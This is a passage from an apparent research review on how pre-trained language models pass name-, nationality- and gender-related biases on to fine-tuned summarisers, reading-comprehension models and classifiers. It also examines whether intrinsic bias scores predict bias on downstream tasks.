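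The direction of the bias can also depend on how it is measured. Both classifiers trained on one collection favoured Bangladeshi identities when measured by how often they labelled a sentence positive, but the BanglaBERT version favoured Indian ones when measured by average sentiment score. The researchers also trained only one classifier for each combination of model and collection. Classifiers from the same checkpoint can differ widely in bias when only the fine-tuning seed changes, so some of the reversals between mBERT and BanglaBERT may be due to chance.

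## Inherited associations in summaries and answers

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so if an inherited link between names and countries influences it, the usual sign is a higher error rate for some group. Researchers can see this only by comparing many decisions. A model that writes text can reveal the same link in a single false statement.

A summariser chooses each word from its whole vocabulary, based on the article and the words it has already written. Suppose the article is about a French athlete with a Japanese name, and the summary so far reads "The athlete was born in". If the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 40% and every other word less, a program that always picks the most probable word writes "Tokyo". Later words depend on earlier ones, so "Japan" is then almost certain to follow, and one uncertain guess can lead to several false details.

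These errors are easy to count because anyone with the article can check the summary against it. But as with a classifier's errors, counting them doesn't show whether the model learned the association in pre-training or from the task data.

### Restoring damaged text

Much of the evidence on summaries comes from two models, BART and PEGASUS. Each has an encoder that processes the whole input in both directions, as BERT does, and a decoder that generates the output from left to right. Neither is strictly a masked language model, but their pre-training extends the masked-word prediction used to train BERT.

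BERT predicts each hidden token separately, and each mask symbol stands for one token. For BART, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, removed stretches of text averaging three tokens, put a single mask symbol in place of each, and shuffled the sentences. In the large model, the gaps cover 30% of the tokens. The decoder has to write out the original document:

loss = sum of −log q(next word | damaged document, words restored so far)

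Linking the name "Tsukahara" to Japan lowers BART's pre-training loss, as it does the masked-word loss, if the two often occur together in the corpus. The decoder can also copy the words that are still visible, so BART is trained both to copy and to guess, whereas a faithful summary requires it to rely on the article.

In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed the sentences that overlapped most with the rest of the document and trained the model to write them from what remained. They left 20% of the selected sentences in the input to encourage copying. They also tried adding BERT's masked-word task, which helped early in pre-training but limited later gains, so they left it out of the final model.

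### Swapping the name in a biography

*Bias in News Summarization* (2023) points out that a summariser's bias is hard to separate from bias already in an ordinary article. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, avoided this problem by changing only the name. They collected Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 countries, keeping the opening paragraph, which states the person's nationality. They replaced each name with that of someone from another country and sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. The summarisers were public versions of BART and PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of about 227,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

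One of the biographies describes Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who won the French 100-metre title five times. The researchers changed only his name, to Naoki Tsukahara, and left the references to France in place. In BART's summary, Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to "a Japanese father and French mother". The biography mentions neither a birthplace nor parents. BART added details that fit the Japanese name, and the French mother reconciles them with the references to France.

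Ladhak and colleagues count a summary as a nationality hallucination if it gives the nationality the new name suggests instead of the one in the biography. BART did this in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names but only 2.8% of those with names from the Americas (the United States, Brazil and Cuba). PEGASUS did so less often, in 4.6% of summaries with Asian names and 0.6% of those with names from the Americas.

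The error rate also depends on which country the biography places the person in. BART described people with French names as French in 5% of American biographies but 51% of Japanese ones. On average, it gave people with European names the wrong nationality in 21% of Asian and African biographies, compared with 6% of American and European ones.

The inserted names belong to real people with Wikipedia pages, so the models might use facts learned about those people rather than associate their names with a country. Ladhak and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names from another list. The table shows average error rates from their heat maps for BART, excluding pairs in which both nationalities are the same.

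| Inserted names | From Wikipedia | From the other list |
|---|---|---|
| German | 12% | 4% |
| French | 18% | 3% |
| Japanese | 33% | 19% |
| Chinese | 16% | 27% |
| Vietnamese | 33% | 33% |

Asian names still had much higher rates than European ones, so Ladhak and colleagues conclude that memorisation does not explain the pattern. But the lower rates for German, French and Japanese names suggest that knowledge of particular people contributes to the errors. The Vietnamese results are identical for every pair of countries, probably because both tests used the same names, so they add no evidence on this point.

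### Guessing a nationality from a name

Ladhak and colleagues measured the association before fine-tuning by giving the pre-trained models the sentence "[name] is a citizen of ___" and checking whether the right country scored highest. Two other wordings gave similar results. The table compares this accuracy with the error rates in the summaries.

| Origin of the name | BART, country guessed | BART, false summaries | PEGASUS, country guessed | PEGASUS, false summaries |
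|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |

The association this probe measures becomes unintended when it overrides the nationality stated in a biography, so a high score alone is not a fault.

Across the 15 countries, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.81 for PEGASUS. For BART, it was 0.83 in the paper's text but 0.80 in a figure. When the researchers fine-tuned BART on two other news collections, the correlation was 0.91 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.94 for the New York Times. The countries whose names BART placed most accurately before fine-tuning therefore tended to have the most false summaries afterwards, whichever collection was used.

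### Copying, cleaner data and fewer trainable weights

These choices affected how often the errors occurred. PEGASUS copied about eight consecutive tokens at a time from the article, compared with two for BART. A summariser that copies "from France" won't write "Japan" in its place, however strongly it associates the name with Japan. PEGASUS's summaries contained far fewer errors overall, even though the pre-trained model recognised Chinese names more often than BART did (87% against 76%).

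Fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail or the New York Times also produced fewer errors than fine-tuning on XSum, which Ladhak and colleagues describe as especially noisy. If a reference summary states something the article doesn't, a model can lower its loss only by guessing it. Fine-tuning on many such examples would reward the model for filling gaps with background knowledge, including by guessing from names.

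Ladhak and colleagues also limited which weights could change during fine-tuning. In one version, they trained only adapters, which, like LoRA, are small sets of new weights added to the model. In another, they trained only the last layer of BART's decoder. ROUGE-L, in the table, measures how closely a summary's wording matches the reference.

| BART on XSum | All weights | Adapters | Last layer |
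|---|---|---|---|
| False summaries, overall | 12.9% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Names from the Americas | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| African names | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| European names | 13.1% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Asian names | 27.1% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 36.4 | 35.1 | 32.6 |
| Average length copied, in tokens | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.7 |

Adapters nearly halved the overall error rate but lowered ROUGE-L by 1.3 points. More copying cannot explain the drop in errors, because the model with adapters copied slightly less than the fully fine-tuned one. Last-layer tuning produced the fewest errors but lowered ROUGE-L by 3.8 points. It also more than doubled the length of the copied passages, so part of its benefit probably comes from copying.

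The error requires both an inherited association and a tendency to use it when the article contradicts it. Adapters reduce the error even though they leave the association in the pre-trained weights, perhaps because they give the model less capacity to learn XSum's pattern of adding facts. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiment did not measure that pattern separately.

According to Ladhak and colleagues, the distribution of errors across nationalities stayed essentially the same. Asian names had the highest error rate and European names the second highest under all three methods, but the proportions changed more. The rate for Asian names was 2.1 times the European rate after full fine-tuning, 1.6 times with adapters and 3.8 times with last-layer tuning. A developer who looks only at the overall rate would miss that last-layer tuning reduced errors for European names much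 more than for Asian ones.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to make a summariser less sensitive to small changes in its input. During fine-tuning on XSum, their program shifts the encoder's output in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to produce the reference summary anyway:

shifted output = encoder output + ε × sign of the loss gradient

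Here ε sets the size of the shift. In BART, the shift lowered the overall rate of false nationalities from 5.6% to 1.8%, and the rate for Asian names from 13.4% to 4.4%. Summary quality also fell, from 43.5 to 40.0 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching words. Flan-T5, which had also been trained to follow instructions, had a rate of only 0.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Asian names again had the highest rate in every model.

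The starting rate of 5.6% is less than half the rate Ladhak and colleagues reported for the same type of model, task data and test. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their own BART instead of using the public checkpoint, so details of fine-tuning may affect the rate as much as some of the remedies do.

### Whether pre-training causes the errors

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that strong name associations in pre-trained models can lead to a significant increase in false summaries. Their correlations are compatible with this but do not establish it, because the researchers did not alter either model's pre-training. With only 15 countries, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.83 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.94, so the differences between the four correlations could easily be due to chance.

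One alternative explanation is that some names are easier to link to one country. BART almost never described a summary's subject as Cuban or Tanzanian because of the inserted name. Cubans share many names with people from other Spanish-speaking countries, and Ladhak and colleagues note that Swahili is a national language of both Tanzania and Kenya. Japanese and Vietnamese names point more clearly to one country. A network could learn these clearer associations more easily from any news collection, including XSum, the one used for fine-tuning. The probe results would then correlate with the false summaries even if the summariser had learned the associations during fine-tuning.

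XSum supplies some of the background knowledge in BART's summaries. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that 30% of the names and other entities in the summaries had no support in the article, though half of these were factually correct. To find where the correct ones came from, the researchers compared a model trained on XSum with one trained on CNN/DailyMail. The entities about which the XSum model was much more confident occurred an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum documents and 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail documents. They conclude that much of this knowledge came from the task data.

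When only the last layer was fine-tuned, 11.6% of the summaries with Asian names were wrong. This is the best evidence that pre-training contributes. All the lower layers kept their pre-trained weights, so whatever information they extracted from "Tsukahara" came from pre-training. Fine-tuning could still have taught the last layer to connect that information to "Japan", just as an output layer on a frozen encoder can learn to use gender.

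A more direct test would be to take summarisers with different pre-training and fine-tune them on the same articles. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) found that pre-training on documents of random character strings gives nearly the same summarisation performance as pre-training on real text. A model pre-trained on such documents could serve the same purpose as the untrained networks in the experiments on biographies, because it could not have learned anything about Japanese names before fine-tuning.

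### First names that belong to famous people

A first name can also carry associations with one famous person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave language models the beginning of a sentence and looked at the next word they predicted. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", GPT-2 XL assigned "Trump" a probability of 99%. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34%, even though the friend is unlikely to be Donald Trump.

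This test required models to continue a text, so it did not use masked models. For reading comprehension, Shwartz and colleagues used RoBERTa, which is a masked model, and XLNet, which predicts tokens in a random order. They wrote 26 templates, each about two people of the same gender. In one, the first person is good with technology and the second avoids it, and the model has to choose who is more likely to run a personal email server. The answer should depend on the descriptions, not on who is named Hillary. They swapped the names and counted how often the answer changed.

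The models were fine-tuned on either SQuAD, where the answer is a passage from a Wikipedia paragraph, or Winogrande, where the model decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Some models were first trained on RACE, a collection of reading comprehension questions from exams.

| RoBERTa model | Correct on the templates | Answers changed by the swap | Changed, five worst templates |
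|---|---|---|---|
| Base, SQuAD | 49.6% | 15.7% | 51.0% |
| Large, SQuAD | 82.2% | 9.8% | 31.2% |
| Large, RACE then SQuAD | 87.9% | 7.7% | 33.8% |
| Large, Winogrande | 90.5% | 2.5% | 12.7% |
| Large, RACE then Winogrande | 96.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

In the large SQuAD model, "Hillary" was the most disruptive name, changing 34.6% of answers. Training on RACE first cut that to 17.1% and lowered the average for all names, but the five worst templates became slightly worse. The RACE step worked much better with Winogrande, where few answers had changed even without it. Shwartz and colleagues describe this step as additional pre-training, but RACE is a labelled task, so in the terms used here it is an extra round of fine-tuning.

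The large SQuAD and Winogrande models came from the same pre-trained RoBERTa, so the task data must affect how much names affect a model's answers. The researchers suspect that Winogrande's many sentences about people with ordinary names teach the model to treat names as interchangeable. Model size had no consistent effect among the SQuAD models. The larger RoBERTa changed fewer answers than the smaller one, but the larger XLNet changed twice as many as its smaller version (14.8% against 7.3%).

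### When a passage contradicts what the model has learned

*On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compared the influence of pre-training and task data more systematically, using three masked models. The researchers renamed the person, organisation or place that answered a question throughout the passage, so that a careful reader could still find the answer. When the new names came from real-world databases, BERT's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.8% on SQuAD, but from 73.4% to 50.4% on TriviaQA.

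The difference probably comes from how the task data were made. People marked the answers in SQuAD, while an automatic method matched TriviaQA's questions with web pages that contain the answer but may not support it. A model trained on such pages cannot always infer the answer from the text, so it is more likely to rely on its associations with a name. Noisy reference summaries could have a similar effect on a summariser.

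Pre-training also affected robustness. When the new names were random strings, accuracy on TriviaQA was 25.4% for BERT, 35.6% for RoBERTa and 51.9% for SpanBERT, a BERT variant that learns to restore runs of several hidden tokens. Further pre-training that hid the names of people, places and organisations made models more robust. Siro and Ajayi (2023) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* that African person names were especially difficult for such systems.

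Models that write their answers can ignore the passage they are given. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and their model still answered "Germany". Larger models gave the original answer more often, across sizes from 60 million to 11 billion weights. But the tendency was strongest for questions that were in the fine-tuning data or similar to it, so the models had learned much of what they remembered during fine-tuning. Training on passages with substituted answers almost eliminated the problem.

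A model is also more likely to give an unfamiliar answer when more text supports it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on false statements about capital cities. Replacing a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the passage's answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. A name may therefore be more likely to mislead a model when a biography is short and mentions France only a few times than when it is long.

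Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the pattern in BART does not hold for every use of names in chat models. *NameBERT* examined GPT-4o's wrong answers to questions about people and found that the nationalities of the people it wrongly named largely mirrored those of the correct answers. This tests the opposite direction, from a question to a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* asked models to infer a user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when they stated their race, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% when a name was the only clue.

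## Whether a pre-trained model's bias score predicts behaviour on a task

A developer who wants to sort biographies by occupation can choose among many public checkpoints. To test the resulting classifiers for bias, the developer has to fine-tune each checkpoint, preferably several times, and find test biographies with known genders. A bias score from the pre-trained model would save most of this work if it predicted how the classifier will treat men and women.

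A bias score could help the developer pick the checkpoint that will lead to the least biased classifier. It could also show, for one checkpoint, in which occupations women will be at a disadvantage. A score can do one of these well and not the other. Suppose every checkpoint links "surgeon" to "he" more strongly than "teacher", and every classifier then treats female surgeons worse than female teachers. The scores correctly predict which occupation is worse affected, but they don't help the developer choose a checkpoint, because the pattern is the same for every checkpoint. The weak rank correlations of Kaneko and colleagues, described earlier, compare models, while the regression of Steed and colleagues and the nationality errors that Ladhak and colleagues counted compare groups within a model.

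### Static word embeddings

The best-known negative result concerns static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), described earlier. WEAT's inventors wanted to reproduce the results of a psychological test in embeddings. Other researchers later used it to judge whether a correction would make applications fairer, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed that it worked for this purpose.

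They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, and made the stereotypes in them weaker or stronger in one of two ways. They either removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fit or contradicted a stereotype, or adjusted the finished embeddings, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. They then froze each set of embeddings, trained a pronoun resolver or a hate speech detector on top, and compared that model's bias with the embeddings' WEAT score.

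No correlation between bias score and behaviour on the task held across all the experiments. For pronoun resolution, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText, which builds words from shared fragments, so changing one word also affects others. For hate speech in English, there was no overall correlation. For recall (how much of the hate speech against each gender the detector found), the correlation was positive when the researchers had adjusted the finished embeddings and negative when they had changed the training text. Hate speech in Spanish showed no overall positive correlation either, whether the targets were women or migrants.

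Because the embeddings were frozen, training on the task could not change the associations that WEAT measures. But the network on top could still learn its own associations from the task data, and these would weaken the correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected models with more layers to be no more predictable.

### Nineteen contextual models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They compared 19 public models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. For each model, they calculated how much a bias score and the model's behaviour on a task each varied between groups, such as racial groups. They then checked whether models with more variation on one measure also had more on the other.

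The table covers only the two tasks for which they fine-tuned the models, detecting toxic comments and detecting hate speech. It leaves out the tasks that involved generating text without fine-tuning. CEAT is a version of WEAT for models whose embeddings depend on context, and Kurita and colleagues introduced the log probability score. Both scores originally used pleasant and unpleasant words. For the last column, the researchers replaced these with words typical of toxic and harmless comments.

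| Groups and task | CEAT | Log probability score | CEAT, toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Gender, hate speech | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Race, toxic comments | −0.06 | −0.37 | 0.08 |
| Race, hate speech | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Religion, toxic comments | 0.28 | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Religion, hate speech | 0.23 | −0.38 | 0.43 |

With 19 models, two unrelated measures will have a correlation between about −0.46 and 0.46 in 95% of cases. Of the twelve correlations with the original word lists, only the 0.73 lies outside this range, and it is too high to be due to chance. But the same score had a correlation of −0.37 with racial bias on the other task, so a developer could not have relied on the score.

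All six CEAT correlations rose when the word list matched the subject of the task. Matching the groups covered by the two measures also helped a little. The correlation between StereoSet's race score and a measure of stereotypes in generated text rose from −0.18 when each covered its own list of racial groups to 0.08 when both covered the same four. Most of the correlations were still too low to be useful, and Cao and colleagues concluded that developers cannot assume that applications built on a fairer language model will be fairer.

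### Measures that disagree with each other

A bias score cannot predict much if a small change in method gives a different result. Delobelle and colleagues tested this with sentence templates meant to add no meaning of their own, such as "This is the ___". They drew 20 random sets of ten occupations from each of two lists, one typically male and one typically female, and measured the bias of each set with several templates. Interchangeable templates would rank the sets in roughly the same order, but many of the correlations between templates were weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation.

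These results came from the embedding of a special token that BERT places at the start of every passage to represent the whole passage. Results from different templates agreed more closely when the researchers used the embedding of the word of interest, because that embedding depends less on the rest of the sentence.

Delobelle and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on the biographies. Some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with the classifiers' gender gaps, and CrowS-Pairs correlated more weakly. They conclude that current measures "do not correlate with unfair allocations in downstream tasks", which is more negative than some of their own results. But with only five models, a correlation would need to be about 0.88 to pass the usual test of significance, and because they compared several measures, one could easily look promising by chance.

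### How easily a probe can extract gender

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) argued that a better measure of bias would more accurately predict behaviour on a task. They trained a probe to predict gender from a model's representations and applied the minimum description length method that Lovering and colleagues used. Their score, compression, is higher when gender is easier to extract.

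They fine-tuned RoBERTa on OntoNotes for pronoun resolution, with and without CDA or the removal of names, and compared compression with results on WinoBias. Compression and the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences had an R² of 0.82, where R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line through the other accounts for. The R² between CEAT and the same gap was only 0.25.

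The R² of 0.82 mostly shows that CDA lowered both measures, because the models fall into two clusters. Those trained with CDA had an average compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while those trained without it had a compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7 points.

On the biographies, compression accounted for between 0.1% and 35% of the variation in the classifiers' bias, depending on how the researchers measured that bias. They suspected that some classifiers were less biased only because of their output layer. To test this, they froze each fine-tuned encoder and trained a new output layer on the original biographies. The last two columns of the table show the correlation between the gap in true-positive rates and the share of women in an occupation.

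| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Compression | Gap correlation | With new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by discarding | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies until each occupation had as many women as men lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 but lowered compression only slightly. Most of the bias came back with a new output layer, so the encoder had kept the information. Compression predicted most measures of bias better after the output layer was replaced, with R² reaching 0.57.

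The experiment does not show whether compression can help a developer choose a pre-trained checkpoint, because all of these classifiers started from the same pre-trained RoBERTa and the researchers measured compression after fine-tuning. The original checkpoint's score would have been the same for every classifier, so it could not have predicted the differences between them. Fine-tuning also changed compression a great deal, from 10.12 to 4.12 on the biographies and from 0.96 to 1.98 on pronoun resolution. Compression may still be a good way to check a fine-tuned encoder before reusing it for another task.

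How well compression predicts the classifiers' bias also depends on the text from which the probe learns. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) repeated the comparison in *Choose Your Lenses*. When they measured both on the biographies, R² was 0.567. When they measured compression on the WinoBias sentences and bias on the biographies, R² was 0.025. Even the ease of extracting gender from the fine-tuned encoder therefore explained almost none of the variation in the classifiers' bias when the two were measured on different kinds of text.

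The bias score measured on the task can be just as unstable. Orgad and Belinkov measured the gender gap in precision for a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the biographies. Precision is the share of people labelled with an occupation who actually have it. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in an occupation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a test set balanced by discarding biographies.

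An invented example shows how the sign of the gap in precision between women and men can change. A classifier recognises 90% of nurses of either gender, and wrongly labels 5% of other women and 2% of other men as nurses. Among 1,000 women, 100 of them nurses, it labels 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so its precision is 67%. Among 1,000 men, 10 of them nurses, it labels 9 correctly and about 20 wrongly, a precision of 31%. If 100 of the men were nurses, it would label 90 correctly and 18 wrongly, a precision of 83%. The classifier is equally prone to mistake women for nurses in both cases, but the gap changes from 36 points in favour of women to 16 points against them. An intrinsic score that predicted one of these results would not predict the other.

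### Matching the word lists

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) questioned the original negative result. They disagreed with Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who considered WEAT and WinoBias about as well matched as possible because both use common career words. One standard WEAT list checks whether mathematics is closer to male words and the arts to female ones, whereas WinoBias tests whether a system expects physicians to be men and secretaries to be women. An embedding could have one of these stereotypes without the other.

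They therefore took the words for WEAT from each task's test data. They also produced 45 sets of embeddings with different levels of bias, more than twice as many as the earlier study. With occupations and pronouns from WinoBias, the rank correlation between WEAT and the WinoBias gap was between 0.83 and 0.91, for both word2vec and fastText. With the standard word lists, it was between −0.22 and 0.11.

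For hate speech, matching the words made little difference. The correlations were between −0.14 and 0.33 for gender and between −0.23 and 0.24 for race. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in how much they depend on single words. In WinoBias, a model has to decide which of two occupations a pronoun refers to, which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a detector's bias depends on more than the embeddings of a few words.

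The strong correlations were found under favourable conditions. Katô and Miyao created the different levels of bias by strengthening or weakening the associations between the WinoBias words and their close neighbours, then measured WEAT on the WinoBias words. Public checkpoints probably differ much less in these associations, and they also differ in many other ways. The embeddings were static, so the results may not hold for BERT. Embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still led to a WinoBias gap of around 10 points, so a zero score did not mean that the system was unbiased.

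### What a weak correlation can hide

The negative results show that the available bias scores predicted task behaviour poorly. Classifiers may still inherit biases from pre-training, because several things can weaken the correlation between score and behaviour even when inheritance is strong.

One is noise. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, and

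observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the task measurement)

In the experiment of D'Amour and colleagues, the pre-training seed explained about 30% of the variation between similarity classifiers, which gives a rough idea of the second reliability, that of a classifier's behaviour. Even a perfect score of the pre-trained model could therefore correlate at most √0.30, or about 0.55, with the behaviour of individual classifiers. Averaging five classifiers per checkpoint would raise this limit to about 0.83, and averaging 20 would raise it to 0.95. If the score has a reliability of 0.5 and the true correlation is 0.8, the expected correlation in a study with one classifier per checkpoint is about 0.31. With 19 models, a correlation of that size would usually not be statistically significant.

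A lack of variation among checkpoints can also hide inherited bias. If all the checkpoints have learned a stereotype equally well from similar web text, they may all pass it on, and the correlation across them will still be close to zero. The task data can hide inherited bias too. In Steed and colleagues' experiment with toxic comments, the inherited pattern became visible only after they removed every mention of the groups from the training data.

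A model can also produce fair results on a task when its encoder contains a lot of gender information. Orgad and colleagues froze a pre-trained RoBERTa and trained only an output layer, using biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The correlation between the gap in true-positive rates and the share of women was just 0.15, even though training had not changed the encoder.

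### What a strong correlation can hide

The biases of the pre-training corpus and the task data can share a cause, so the pre-trained model's bias scores can correlate strongly with the fine-tuned classifier's gaps even if the classifier inherited no bias. To control for this, researchers could also correlate the scores with the gaps of a network trained only on the biographies. The correlation would be evidence of inheritance only to the extent that it is stronger for the classifier built on the pre-trained model.

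Deliberately changing the pre-trained model avoids much of this problem. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) did this with the causal models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. They asked each model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and trained it to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities. An extra term in the loss kept the model's answers to neutral prompts close to the original ones. They then made predictions from credit, employment and income data sets, either by fine-tuning the models or by using features from the models in another classifier.

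Their correction made the predictions fairer in most settings, with little loss of accuracy. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across public models. It does not establish that a lower score leads to a fairer classifier when the models also differ in other ways, such as size or corpus. The questions were about money and employment, as were the tasks, and this match may have helped for the same reason that matched word lists did.

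### One measure on both sides

Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple removed the mismatch between measures by using the same one, which they call selection bias, before and after adaptation. For each of the 40 occupations in WinoBias, it is the difference between how often a model chooses the occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun and how often when it contains a female one. They first calculated it from the model's next-word probabilities, then from its answers to the same sentences posed as multiple-choice questions, with or without a few solved examples.

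They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral. Within each model, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94. For questions about other characteristics, it was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) also told the models to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny, and the correlations for gender stayed at 0.92 or higher.

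A high correlation under prompting does not contradict the results on fine-tuning, because prompting changes no weights and so task data cannot overwrite what the model learned in pre-training. The same network processes nearly the same sentences twice, so the correlation mainly shows that its biases depend little on the form of the question.

The correlation also reflects the order of the occupations, so it can stay high even when the size of the bias changes. In Llama 3 70B, prompting without examples reduced the average selection bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, with a correlation of 0.94. The average bias before prompting also didn't reliably predict how the models would rank afterwards. Falcon 40B had less bias than Llama 3 8B before prompting (29.5% against 36.9%) but slightly more afterwards (28.2% against 27.8%).

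Some prompts broke the pattern. When Sivakumar and colleagues began the prompt for Llama 3 8B with reversed stereotypes, such as the statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, the correlation became −0.62. The same weights can therefore produce nearly opposite biases, depending on the prompt.

Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning is more relevant to fine-tuning, because instruction tuning does change the weights. Across the 40 occupations, the correlation between the original and tuned models' selection bias was 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. The average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. The associations evidently survived tuning, at least in these two models.

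A developer who fine-tunes BERT on biographies still cannot assume the same, because instruction data cover many tasks and may not contain any label that depends on a person's occupation. Both scores also came from next-word probabilities, so the comparison shows that an association persisted in the model but not how much it affects decisions on a task. A shared cause may also contribute to the correlation, since the biases in all of these models resemble the shares of men and women in US occupations. It would help to know how well the original Mistral's scores predict the tuned Falcon's. If that correlation were also close to 0.98, the figures would be weak evidence of what a particular model inherits.

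In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied models that match images with text. They measured how close photographs of faces were to positive and negative words in the models' embeddings, then had the models retrieve words for each photograph and calculated how positive those words were. Across 114 analyses of this and similar kinds, with three models and six groups defined by race and gender, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.83. A strong correlation is to be expected, because the models had no fine-tuning and retrieve words using the same embeddings from which the researchers calculated the bias score. The correlation varied between groups, however, which Ghate and colleagues take as a sign that the link is not automatic. They also cite a 2023 study by Cabello and colleagues that found no consistent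 correlation in such models after fine-tuning.

### From an association to a decision

Prompted models can also have a strong association that barely affects their decisions. Abdullah X (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*. Given only a Chilean surname, the models first guessed what kind of school or university the person had attended by dividing 100 points among the options. They then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared several times, with identical qualifications but a different surname.

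All eight models gave more high-status points to surnames associated with the Chilean elite than to common ones, by between 6 and 62 points, though the smallest difference was not significant. In five models, the surname's effect on the scores was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. These five included Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the largest difference in the guessing task. Only Llama 4 Maverick significantly favoured elite surnames in its decisions, by just under a tenth of a standard deviation, and its association was among the weakest.

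Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The correlation is also hard to interpret because surnames had so little effect on the models' decisions. The small size of the effects is more informative. Every applicant came with four kinds of relevant evidence, which left little need to guess from the surname, much as a detailed biography leaves little need to guess from the pronoun.
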